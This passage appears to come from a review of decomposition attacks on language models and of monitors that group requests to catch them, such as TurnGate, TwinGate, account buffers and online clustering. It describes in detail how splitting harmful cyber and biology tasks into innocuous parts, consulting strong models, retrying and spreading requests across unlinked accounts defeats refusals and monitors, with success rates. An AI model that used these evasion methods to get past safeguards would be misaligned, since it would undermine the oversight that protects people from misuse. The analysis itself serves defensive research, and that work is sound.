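An AUC of 0.76 is also far too low for a usable filter. Brown and colleagues varied the share of prompts that served a harmful task. When that share was one in a hundred, 98.5% of the alarms were false at a threshold that caught 90% of those prompts. The false alarms were biology questions of a kind that models normally answer, so they give some idea of what honest biologists would face.

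### Capability laundering

GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models in these tests are no longer the newest. In September 2026, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported tests on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*. In the attack, which they call *capability laundering*, a small model with its refusals removed runs on the attacker's computer, works on the harmful task, and consults a strong model when it gets stuck. Each consultation starts afresh, so the strong model receives neither the overall aim nor its own earlier answers.

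The cybersecurity tests used 43 puzzles from the CyBench benchmark and 43 real software flaws from another benchmark, BountyBench. The researchers counted a task only if the strong model could solve it within three attempts but refused it under an added safety prompt, and the small model failed it in three attempts without consultation. The small model had the same software support with and without the consultant, so that any gain would come from the consultant's answers. The table gives the number of qualifying tasks and how many of them the small model solved with the consultant's help.

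| Small model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The small model's skill made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B solved more than half of its CyBench tasks with either consultant, while the 12B version solved few. Size and unaided ability do not fully explain the differences between models. Muse Glimmer is nearly as large as Gemma 4 31B but solved no BountyBench tasks. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but Gemma gained more from the consultants.

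On one BountyBench task, Gemma 4 31B examined the software itself, consulted three times about specific obstacles, and tested each answer before going on. Muse Glimmer kept asking the consultant to read files that were only on the attacker's machine. In its attempts with Opus 4.8, 19 of the 66 replies it received were explicit refusals, and it never produced a working result. An attacker needs a model or a person that can work out what is missing and use the answers.

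These experiments come closer to the missing comparison because they test the same strong model with and without the instruction to refuse. The instruction stopped the model from doing the whole task but did not stop it from supplying enough help with the parts. However, the instruction came from an added prompt, not from refusal training. Without that prompt, and with the companies' own safeguards still in place, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 25, so a real attacker could have asked for those solutions directly. Russinovich and colleagues also do not report results for consultations without the added prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the prompt reduced the help.

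The companies' own safeguards matter more in the biology tests. GPT-5.5 gave almost nothing useful when asked directly about eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack, with or without the added prompt. An expert wrote a scoring guide for each step, and Grok 4.3 marked the answers out of 100. Gemma 4 31B scored 62.3 alone and 83.1 when it could consult GPT-5.5.

Most of that difference came from the supporting software, which included instructions for splitting the task and details of the scoring guide. It raised the score to 75.3 without consulting the strong model. The strong model's help added only the last 7.8 points. The scores measure the quality of written plans as judged by a model, and Russinovich and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world success.

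GPT-5.5's safeguards did seem to limit the help on some steps. Consultation helped most, by up to about 14 points, where the missing knowledge was ordinary laboratory science with many legitimate uses. It helped less where OpenAI's input classifiers blocked more of the requests, and not at all on one step concerned with releasing an agent. Blocking individual requests can therefore work when the requests themselves point to a weapon, as the argument predicts, because few honest people send such requests.

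### Agents that carry out the parts

With agents, the parts of the task are actions as well as questions. DecompBench, the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, has agents work in a simulated office with databases, shared files and messaging, on harmful tasks such as stealing data and falsifying records. The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then as a sequence of about six separate requests. They cleared the conversation after every request but kept the agent's changes to the files and databases.

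Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. After the split, they refused something in 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and their complete success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3 Coder 30B, refused few of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0% after the split.

The agent refused individual requests even less often than those rates suggest, because one refusal was enough to count the whole task as refused. If each task had six requests and the refusals were independent, a rate of 16.6% per task would mean about 3% per request. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the failures.

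The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but failed to complete any, so the attack needed a more capable agent.

DecompBench is weaker evidence for the claim that *permissible* requests defeat refusal training. The model that split the tasks had instructions to hide harmful details, so some of the requests are disguised rather than harmless. The safety classifiers that passed nearly all of them read each request without the files it referred to. An agent that inspected those files before acting could have found the harm in some cases. Such cases are closer to payload splitting, and a safeguard that follows the agent's work might catch them. The drop in refusals still shows that these agents relied heavily on a request's stated purpose when deciding whether to refuse.

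### Could models infer the purpose or refuse more?

A model can infer why someone is asking only when the wording reveals the purpose, as it did in some of the subqueries that GPT-5 refused. The requests for the secure upload script and the average pay of four colleagues contain no trace of the purpose. The model could ask the user for a reason, but an attacker can give the budget planner's reason as easily as the planner can.

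Providers could instead accept more wrongful refusals, but this would hurt honest users who ask many questions as well as attackers. If the model refuses each request independently 30% of the time, someone with a single question gets an answer 70% of the time, but an attacker who needs six answers gets all six only 12% of the time, and so does an honest engineer or biologist whose project needs six. Attackers may also be able to rephrase a refused subquery or do without it.

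The GPT-5 results don't show how many answers an attacker can do without. The model answered 48.3% of subqueries. At that rate, six independent subqueries would all be answered about 1% of the time, yet the attack found the right option in about half the cases. Either the attacker could manage without some of the answers, or the refusals were concentrated on certain questions. Brown and colleagues report only the average, which fits both explanations. If refusals were concentrated, stricter training might protect the remaining questions too, but if attackers can do without some answers, the model would have to refuse nearly everything related to the task.

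Russinovich and colleagues argue that blocking every formula, small routine or technical detail that could contribute to misuse would substantially hinder legitimate work. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect, and neither did Brown and colleagues or the study behind DecompBench. The effect probably depends on the subject. Refusing more questions about releasing a biological agent would inconvenience few people, while refusing ordinary programming requests would make the model useless to millions.

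In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues considered the extreme case of a model that accepts only requests from an approved list and gives only approved answers. A provider could in principle check every combination of those answers in advance. They concede that the number of combinations could make this impractical, and the model would amount to a large lookup table.

The safety prompt in the capability laundering experiments already included an instruction for the strong model to judge the total help it had given in the conversation. But each consultation began a new conversation, so the model had no earlier help to count.

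## Monitors that judge requests together

A safeguard outside the model can track related requests that the model could not track itself. To build one, a provider has to choose which requests to group, what to store about them, when to judge the group, and what to do if the monitor flags a possible attack. Grouping comes first because later steps cannot correct a grouping mistake. Sun and colleagues point out that splitting one attacker's requests into separate histories can let the attack through, while merging the requests of unrelated people can make harmless use look like an attack.

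### Grouping by conversation

The easiest group to form is a single conversation, because the service already has all of it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a *sequential monitor* for this case in 2025. In the version that Pramod and colleagues describe, a language model separate from the assistant does the following whenever a new message appears:

1. It reads the whole conversation so far.
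2. It rates how suspicious the tasks are when taken together.
3. If the rating reaches a threshold, the service blocks the conversation. If not, the monitor waits for the next message and starts again.

The monitor stores nothing beyond the conversation and doesn't need to link accounts. Li and colleagues note that a monitor with a wide observation scope can still intervene before a dialogue is complete. However, it requires a model call for every message, and each call processes more text than the last. Over ten messages of equal length, the monitor reads 55 messages' worth of text.

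Yueh-Han and colleagues also built a test set, DecomposedHarm, by turning harmful tasks into sequences of harmless-looking requests. The agent part has 582 human-checked harmful sequences and 583 benign ones. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen requests, and a label marks the one at which the harmful aim becomes achievable. A monitor gets credit for a flag at or before that request, so even a flag on the first request counts as a success.

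Pramod and colleagues had a language model act out the agent's side of these sequences, including its tool use. Monitors that judged the agent's latest action distinguished harmful sequences from benign ones with an AUC of 0.95, but were poor at finding where the harm began. Part of that score may come from sequences with an openly forbidden step, like the phishing email, which a stateless check could also stop.

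### Finding the answer that completes the task

A monitor that reads only the user's messages cannot account for how much the assistant has revealed. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that this matters because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how detailed the answers are. Their monitor, TurnGate, checks each answer before releasing or withholding it. It looks for the *closure turn*, the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim.

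If the colleague asks for both payroll averages in one chat, TurnGate should release the first and withhold the second. But if the assistant had answered the first question with only a broad pay band, the second answer would not reveal Ana's salary, so TurnGate should release both.

To get training data, Shen and colleagues built dialogues with an attack program that searches for harmless-looking questions and changes course when an answer doesn't help. They ran it on harmful aims in chemistry and cybersecurity, and an evaluator marked the closure turn of each successful dialogue. They then ran the same program on safe aims that involved similar technical language, which gave them 8,000 dialogues of each kind.

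They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pass every turn before closure and block the closure turn. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise the model for missing the closure turn, blocking a benign dialogue, or blocking an attack too early. The penalty for blocking too early was smaller if the block came close to closure.

The table gives results on dialogues held back from training. The first column shows the share of benign dialogues that each monitor blocked, and the other three columns divide up the attacks.

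| Monitor | Benign dialogues blocked | Attacks blocked before closure | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, given the dialogue and answer | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2), user's messages only | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| Untrained monitor (GPT-5.2), messages and answers | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
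| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard was given the whole dialogue and still missed almost every attack, so a wider scope does not help a classifier that looks for openly harmful text. Without special training, GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks with access to the answers than the sequential monitor did without it, though GPT-5.2 also blocked half as many benign dialogues. TurnGate's advantage therefore probably comes more from training on the closure turn than from access to the answers.

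TurnGate blocked one benign dialogue in six. Shen and colleagues chose those dialogues to resemble attacks, so TurnGate should block ordinary users less often, but that might not be true for a working chemist. The training also carried over poorly between subjects. TurnGate missed 20.8% of cybersecurity attacks after training on cybersecurity and 50.3% after training on chemistry.

More attempts also helped attackers. When the attack program could react to TurnGate's decisions, it succeeded on 26% of harmful aims within five attempts and on just under 68% within 25. According to Shen and colleagues, TurnGate itself adds very little delay. But it needs the finished answer, so the user cannot read the reply as the assistant writes it.

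*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into four parts. One small model checks the aim of the request, any authority the user claims, the drift of the conversation, and finally the answer. A bad verdict on any of these is enough to block. The test attacks included 50 that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions within one conversation, and the success rate of those 50 fell from 30% to 2%.

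The answer check made 21 of the 39 blocks on those attacks and the drift check made 14. In more than half of the blocked attacks, therefore, the model had already produced an answer that the check flagged as harmful, which makes them jailbreaks rather than decomposition attacks in the strict sense. The design needs three or four model calls per turn and refused 8% of harmless XSTest prompts. Guida and colleagues did not measure the delay these calls add or how often the design stops harmless multi-turn conversations.

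### A memory for each account

If the colleague asks for the two averages in separate chats, a conversation monitor never has both. A monitor could instead judge all of an account's requests together. In their study of covert misuse, Brown and colleagues first considered a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the account's most recent requests. The classifier can take in fewer than 100 at a time, so an old subquery drops out of the window, however revealing it was.

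Their alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones:

1. A version of Llama Guard, tuned on examples of decomposition, scores each new request by itself.
2. The monitor keeps the account's highest-scoring requests, up to 30 of them, and discards the rest.
3. A judge model reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse.
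4. If it finds one, the service flags the account and denies its later requests.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated accounts with 10 to 400 earlier requests. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, and only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the tuned Llama Guard. The tuned classifier was better at judging single prompts, but the larger model improved more with the history.

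Ordinary requests mixed into the stream lower the precision of both the window and the buffer. Even at an AUC of 0.86, a randomly chosen attacker's account scores as less suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 14% of the time. Brown and colleagues give precision-recall curves but no single false-positive rate, so a provider would have to choose a threshold and measure the rate on its own traffic.

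The buffer adds little overhead, since it stores a few requests per account and makes one extra model call for each new request. However, the provider must be able to trace every request to a stable account. Some evidence from a related field suggests that choosing what to remember matters more than remembering a lot. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study of coding agents that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Tracking how suspicion built up exposed the agents, while showing a monitor more history did not.

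### Ana's salary in the buffer

Suppose the payroll assistant has such a buffer that holds three requests. The colleague uses the assistant for three weeks, and the first classifier gives these invented scores, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful.

| Day | Request | Score | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to book leave | 0.01 | Leave |
| 3 | How the company sets pay grades | 0.10 | Grades, leave |
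| 8 | Average pay of Ana's team | 0.20 | Team average, grades, leave |
| 9–20 | Twelve questions about spreadsheets | 0.02 each | Team average, grades, one spreadsheet question |
| 21 | Average pay of the four other than Ana | 0.30 | Average of the four, team average, grades |

On day 21, the judge reads the requests for the two averages together and can work out that the answers would give Ana's salary. It flags the account, although neither request scored above 0.30. With a rolling window of the last ten requests, the spreadsheet questions would have pushed out the request for the team average. The monitor has stored three requests and their scores but none of the answers, which it doesn't need here because exact averages for these two groups would reveal the salary whatever their values.

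The flag also has to come in time. In Brown and colleagues' procedure, it stops the account's *later* requests. If the assistant releases the second average while the judge is still reading, the colleague learns the salary and the flag is useful only for an investigation. To prevent the leak, the service must hold the answer until the judge has finished.

The budget planner, who asks only for the average of the four, has no team average in the buffer and gets an answer. But a manager who compares the team's pay with and without its highest earner asks both questions, and if that earner is Ana, the manager's buffer looks just like the colleague's. The judge can establish that someone can work out Ana's salary, but the company would have to check the manager's access rights to establish whether the manager is entitled to know it.

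The buffer's weakness is that it keeps requests based on scores from a classifier that sees each one alone, so the most innocent-looking subqueries are dropped first. If the colleague had asked three sensitive but unrelated questions that each scored 0.40, both averages would have dropped out of the buffer. This happens less often with 30 places instead of three, but someone in human resources might fill all 30 in a week.

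### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

If a friend asks the second question, the colleague's buffer holds only half of the attack. The monitor then needs some other way to bring the two requests together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by their content. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. For every new request, the monitor works as follows:

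1. An ordinary monitor rates the request and its conversation from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. The system computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster.
3. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and drops duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious by itself, or if enough suspicion has built up in the cluster, a judge model reads the request together with the cluster's top entries and allows or refuses it.

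The system adds the highest scores in the cluster and calls the judge if the total is high enough. If the threshold were 1.2, one request with a score of 0.3 would not trigger the judge, but five would, because their total is 1.5. Each request must also reach a minimum score to count, so that many harmless requests don't trigger the judge together.

Clustering also makes the monitor fast enough for live traffic, because it compares each request with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the earlier requests. For about 99% of requests, the delay is close to that of the ordinary monitor. For the rest, most of the delay comes from the judge.

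To test the system, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which one model splits a cybersecurity task among several GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts. They hid 50 of these attacks in a stream of benign conversations. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of the benign conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of the attacks and refused something in 2.72% of the benign conversations.

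With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of the harmful conversations and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, either monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 benign conversations in a stream of 27,200 benign and 272 harmful ones. The advantage of clustering narrowed as the share of benign conversations grew, and real traffic probably has an even smaller share of attacks than this test.

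The monitor detected attacks up to 31% sooner. However, an attack counts as detected once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and the attacker may already have useful answers by then.

Six people with full access to the design then attacked it for two months. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge, and that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster long enough to cause false alarms. In the final version, a request can belong to several clusters, and the judge reads only the most suspicious entries.

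In the exercise, Brown and colleagues unexpectedly found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try variants of it in one session after another, even when they change accounts. Stateful aggregation is therefore worth using against jailbreaks too, particularly the repeated attempts that wore down the defences in earlier tests.

This design can work without linking accounts to the same person, but only if the parts of an attack look alike. The two payroll averages do, but many tasks require knowledge from fields that share little vocabulary.

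### Grouping by likely purpose

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to solve that problem by training an embedding to reflect a request's possible purpose instead of its topic. They also assumed that the service has no usable information about who sent a request, which is the strictest assumption about linking.

Sun and colleagues had three models split 8,681 harmful aims into parts for training. The training pulls together the embeddings of each original request and all its parts. Including the original helps because two parts may have nothing in common except their connection to it. The training also pushes harmless requests away from these groups, but leaves the harmless requests spread out. When the team pulled harmless requests together too, detection collapsed.

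In use, TwinGate makes two comparisons with the stored requests of all users:

1. A standard embedding shows whether the new request is nearly the same as an earlier one. If it is, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
2. If not, TwinGate uses the specially trained embedding to look for an earlier request with the same likely purpose. If it finds one close enough, it blocks the new request.
3. It stores both embeddings and the decision.

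On aims that were not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the attacks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. When Sun and colleagues required three matching earlier requests instead of one, TwinGate caught only 51%.

TwinGate is fast because its two models are small and can run while the main model is processing the request. On four GPUs, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 0.3 seconds.

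TwinGate cut the success rate of an automated attack from about 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker had the trained model's exact weights. An attacker could also fill the shared memory with misleading requests to get honest users refused. Sun and colleagues tried this, and the false-positive rate did not rise.

However, the benign test requests came from general collections of instructions, not matched controls. In the payroll case, suppose the colleague asks for the team's average, and then a budget planner who has never met the colleague asks for the average of the other four. TwinGate has no accounts to tell them apart, so if it detects the purpose at all, it refuses the planner. It then repeats that refusal to anyone who asks in nearly the same words. Sun and colleagues later tested ten policies using matched controls and accounts that the service could not link. None of the policies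 both stopped the attacks and stayed within strict limits on wrongful blocks.

The table sets the five main designs side by side.

| Design | What it must link | Attacks caught | Honest use blocked | Computing and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor (GPT-5.2) | Messages in one conversation | 58.8% | 35.2% of lookalike dialogues | One model call per message |
| TurnGate | Messages and answers in one conversation | 82.3% | 16.6% of lookalike dialogues | One small-model call per turn, after the answer is complete |
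| Account buffer (Llama 3 70B) | All requests from one account | AUC of 0.86 | No single rate | One score and one judge call per request |
| Online clustering | Similar requests from any account | 65.8% | 1.47% of conversations | Little extra delay for about 99% of requests |
| TwinGate | Requests with a similar purpose from any account | 77% | Under 0.2% of requests | Two small models, under 0.3 seconds for 99% of requests |

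TwinGate and online clustering cannot be ranked by their false-positive rates. TwinGate's rate is far lower, but it is measured per request, while online clustering's is per conversation. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would cause a false alarm in about 2% of ten-request conversations. The two designs were also tested against different attacks.

### What to do after a flag

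TwinGate and the clustering monitor refuse the current request, TurnGate ends the conversation, and the account buffer blocks the user's account. Each of these responses does more harm than the last when it is a mistake. The budget planner can ask a person in payroll after one wrongful refusal, but a wrongful account block also takes away the assistant for everything else.

None of these monitors seems accurate enough to block accounts without human review. Pramod and colleagues assume a fixed capacity for review and set the threshold so that a monitor flags no more than a chosen share of benign traffic. A provider could refuse a doubtful request at once, since a mistaken refusal does little harm, and have someone examine the account before suspending it. Anthropic has overturned some bans, which suggests that an appeal process is necessary in any case.

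A monitor can keep the last piece from the attacker without refusing outright. Shen and colleagues suggest that future monitors could steer the user towards a safe and helpful answer instead. On day 21, the assistant could give the average of the four rounded to the nearest 5,000. The colleague would then know only that Ana earns between 50,000 and 70,000, while the planner would have a figure good enough for a rough budget. Like adding noise, this approach is harder to apply to a program or a set of instructions.

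### The cost in privacy

Every design that looks beyond one conversation has to keep data that users might prefer the provider to delete. The account buffer holds only 30 requests, but they are the ones that look worst. For an honest user, those could include a worried question about an overdose or a nurse's question about a poison. Online clustering raises a greater privacy concern because its judge reads material from several people's conversations together, and most of those people have done nothing wrong.

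TwinGate works without users' names, but it stores an embedding of every request from every user. A person can't read an embedding, but it is designed to preserve what the request was about, so it should still be protected. Sun and colleagues observe that strong identity checks would help a provider connect an attacker's accounts but would reduce access and privacy. Much of this burden would fall on people with good reasons for staying anonymous.

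One remedy is to store less, by limiting the size of a buffer or dropping duplicates from a cluster. Analysing conversations in bulk can also reduce the need to read individual ones. Anthropic's Clio, which its developers describe as privacy-preserving, groups millions of conversation snippets to reveal coordinated abuse. But Brown and colleagues point out that its developers published no figures on how well it detects such abuse, so outsiders cannot tell how much the privacy measures reduce detection.

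The other remedy is to delete records sooner. Sun and colleagues say that keeping TwinGate's records indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles and exhaust its memory. When the memory is full, TwinGate merges similar records and keeps those that new requests still match. Detection held up well when the memory had room for only 25% of all requests, even with the parts of each attack spread as far apart as possible among other traffic, but it declined noticeably at 15%.

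Even a quarter of all requests can cover only a short period. One of the graphics processors in their tests could hold about 6 million requests. At 1,700 requests a second, it would fill in an hour, and merging might extend that to four. A provider can add hardware to cover weeks, but it then stores weeks of everyone's requests. If the payroll assistant deleted its records after 14 days, it would no longer have the colleague's earlier request for the team's average, and on day 23 it would answer the question about the other four.

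## What aggregation can achieve when accounts cannot be linked

Monitors that judge requests together depend on grouping them correctly. If the colleague asks for one payroll average and a friend asks for the other from an unlinked account, the service cannot reliably group their requests. In August 2026, Sun et al. worked out how well any monitor could do when accounts cannot be linked, and then tested ten policies.

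A provider can easily confuse linkable groups with access coalitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can attribute to one user from accounts, timing, network routing and other metadata. An *access coalition* is a person or a set of people who pool the answers they receive. A colleague and a friend who share answers, but whose requests the service cannot link, form one coalition but two linkable groups. An office that shares an account is one linkable group, even if its members never compare answers.

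Suppose the log shows one account asking on Monday for the average pay of Ana's five-person team, and another asking on Tuesday for the average pay of the other four members. If the accounts belong to a colleague of Ana's and a friend, they can combine the answers and work out Ana's salary. If they belong to a manager and a budget planner who never speak, neither learns it. The log is identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies only on the log must treat them the same way.

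Further analysis of the log cannot help detect pooling. Sun and colleagues prove that draft answers, embeddings, classifier scores and the model's internal activations add no evidence about pooling, because the service computes them all from the same requests. A better judge model may identify more reliably what the two averages reveal together, but it still cannot determine whether anyone has both.

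### The best trade-off with one attempt

To find the limit, Sun and colleagues imagined a defender with the complete log, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request contributes to each forbidden task. The defender lacks only the knowledge of who pools the answers. The attacker fixes the requests in advance and sends each one once. Nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request for a part of the task from honest requests for the same part. The lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee across all the tasks is then

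success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of matched controls the defender expects to block during the attack, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Blocking one part is enough to stop a task, so for each task the defender chooses the part that the fewest honest people request, and D is the sum of those numbers over all the tasks.

Suppose ten honest people ask for the team's average salary and four ask for the average without Ana. Protecting her salary requires wrongly refusing those four people, so D is 4. A defender willing to make only two wrongful refusals on average can block those requests half the time, and the attack then succeeds half the time.

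The dataset has 91 tasks made up of 365 parts, or *operations*. With one matched control for each operation, D is 91, so stopping every attack requires blocking 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.93%. A 1% limit on blocked controls allows 3.65 blocks, which leaves attack success at about 96%. Sun and colleagues actually collected 11,393 controls, spread unevenly over the operations. With those, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack requires blocking 17.54% of the controls, and a 1% limit leaves attack success at about 94%.

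The formula also shows which tasks a defender can protect with little harm to honest users. If almost no honest users request one necessary part of a task, the defender can refuse that part to everyone. This is how OpenAI's filters could refuse to help with releasing a biological agent without knowing who was asking.

### When honest users are recognisable

A defence can also work if honest requests keep coming from accounts the service recognises. Suppose only two payroll officers usually ask for averages with one person left out, and they do so every month. The assistant can answer these requests from their accounts and refuse the first one from any new account. The colleague's friend then gets no answer, and the officers miss at most an answer or two at the start.

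In the dataset, this kind of rule could stop every one-attempt attack, but it also stopped some matched controls. For the same requests, it stopped about 0.80% of controls when honest users of each part shared a stable, recognisable group, and 17.54% when every honest user arrived through a new account.

Sun and colleagues also generated random groupings between those extremes. With a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, median attack success was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. Where a real service would fall is unknown, because public conversation datasets don't reliably link accounts or show who shared answers.

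### Retries and feedback

An attacker who can try again does better. If each part allows up to R attempts and the defender may block a share β of honest requests, the formula becomes

success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

Here d is the share of honest users the defender would have to refuse in order to stop every task. The values β = 0.01 and d = 0.0506 reproduce the median result above. With one attempt, success is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80%. With sixteen attempts, R − (R − 1) × β is 15.85 and success is 98.75%. In the favourable grouping, where one attempt never succeeded, success at the same limit is still 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

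Some of this rise depends on how the formula counts harm to honest users. It assumes that they retry as persistently as the attacker, so one of them goes without an answer only after sixteen refusals. If the provider limits refusals to 1% of honest requests, only 0.063% of honest users never get an answer. If it instead accepted that 1% of honest *users* would never get one, attack success would stay at 80% however many attempts it allowed, but it would refuse about 14% of honest requests if it allowed sixteen. Retries therefore mean that the same protection requires refusing more honest requests, but not necessarily leaving more honest users without an answer.

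Attackers can also learn from refusals which versions of a request fail. If the best version of each request passes half the time, an attacker who needs three parts succeeds 12.5% of the time with one independent attempt at each and 91% with five. In 3,072 simulated settings, a standard trial-and-error method that received only "allowed" or "blocked" reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted. The defender cannot learn from blocks in the same way, because it does not find out whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

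### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The theory covers an ideal defender, so Sun and colleagues also tested policies that a service could run. Each task was a synthetic cybersecurity programming job that two commercial models had refused outright. A local model, modified to remove its refusals, split the job into parts. A commercial model then answered those parts, and its answers had to work together when run.

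The matched controls ask for the same working code in harmless settings. Across repeated runs, the researchers rotated which of the equivalent requests counted as the attacker's, so that no policy could succeed by memorising the attacker's phrasing. They set each policy's threshold on separate tasks and required the policy to block at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

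The table gives results for one attempt at each part. The unfamiliar tasks come from 11 families that were not used to train or calibrate any defence.

| Policy | Attack success, main test | Controls blocked, main test | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Controls blocked, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
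| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Online clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge given descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge reading neutral summaries | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
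| Perfect recognition, all users pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy came close to stopping the attacks within both limits. Several blocked nothing because every threshold that caught attacks also blocked too many honest requests. On unfamiliar tasks, the sequential monitor stopped nearly every attack, but only by refusing almost two-thirds of the matched controls. Poorly chosen thresholds were not the main problem, because even when the researchers chose them again using the unfamiliar tasks, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3% at a 1% limit and 60.3% at a 10% limit.

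The last policy in the table uses an exact list of which request supplies which part, which no real service has. It treats everyone's answers as if one person held them all, and blocks any request that would complete a task. When Sun and colleagues instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, the policy blocked no controls but also stopped no attacks, because every attack request came from a new account. A monitor that also had a record of who pooled the answers would stop every attack without blocking any honest requests.

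Most of the scoring methods could recognise what a request provides, but none could reliably tell attack requests from matched controls. Five of the eight distinguished requests for protected parts from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. Four of those five at first seemed just as good at telling the original attack requests from the controls, but every control began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way the researchers had produced it. After they removed that text, all eight methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing.

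Retries removed most of the little protection that remained. In a more favourable test, the word-pattern classifier held one-attempt attack success to 8.75%, and the policy that matched requests to known parts held it to zero, both within the limits. One retry with an equivalent request raised success to about 99% against each. On the unfamiliar tasks, where honest requests for the same parts were common, every policy within the limits let all the attacks succeed by the second attempt. Where such requests were scarce, attack success against the sequential monitor was 39.8% with one attempt and 84.2% with five.

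### How far the result carries

The 100% success rate without a defence partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Sun and colleagues screened 491 tasks, kept the 262 whose parts ran correctly and worked together, and then chose the 91 with enough controls. The 229 tasks dropped in screening all failed because the code or its assembly did not work, and none failed because of a refusal. Without a defence, the attack worked on 53.4% of the screened tasks (262 of 491). Each part had only one try at this stage, so a persistent attacker might have completed more.

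The monitors were also tested under poor conditions. The four policies that used a language model as judge all used a small one, with two billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the matched controls, the actual request began after that point. TwinGate, which had caught more than 76% of attacks in the original tests by Sun and colleagues, read less than 5% of a typical request. It still blocked nothing within the limits after the later team repaired its input, but the table remains a poor guide to how a large, well-adapted monitor would perform. The policy with perfect recognition is better evidence, because a better judge could not improve its result.

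The assumption that attack requests look like honest ones is also open to doubt. The experiment enforces it by rotating the roles, and the researchers had generated the matched controls from the attack requests. They defend the assumption by arguing that attackers choose their own wording and can imitate whatever honest people write. That is reasonable for common programming requests, but testing it for rarer subjects would require measurements on natural traffic.

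The best counter-evidence comes from Brown and colleagues' tests of online clustering. Their testers used 1,159 user identities, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Attackers therefore leave traces that connect their accounts, at least when they repeat themselves. But the benign traffic in the main experiments came from general coding and web tasks, with no matched controls, so a cluster of suspicious requests was more likely to contain an attack than it would be in Sun and colleagues' test. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

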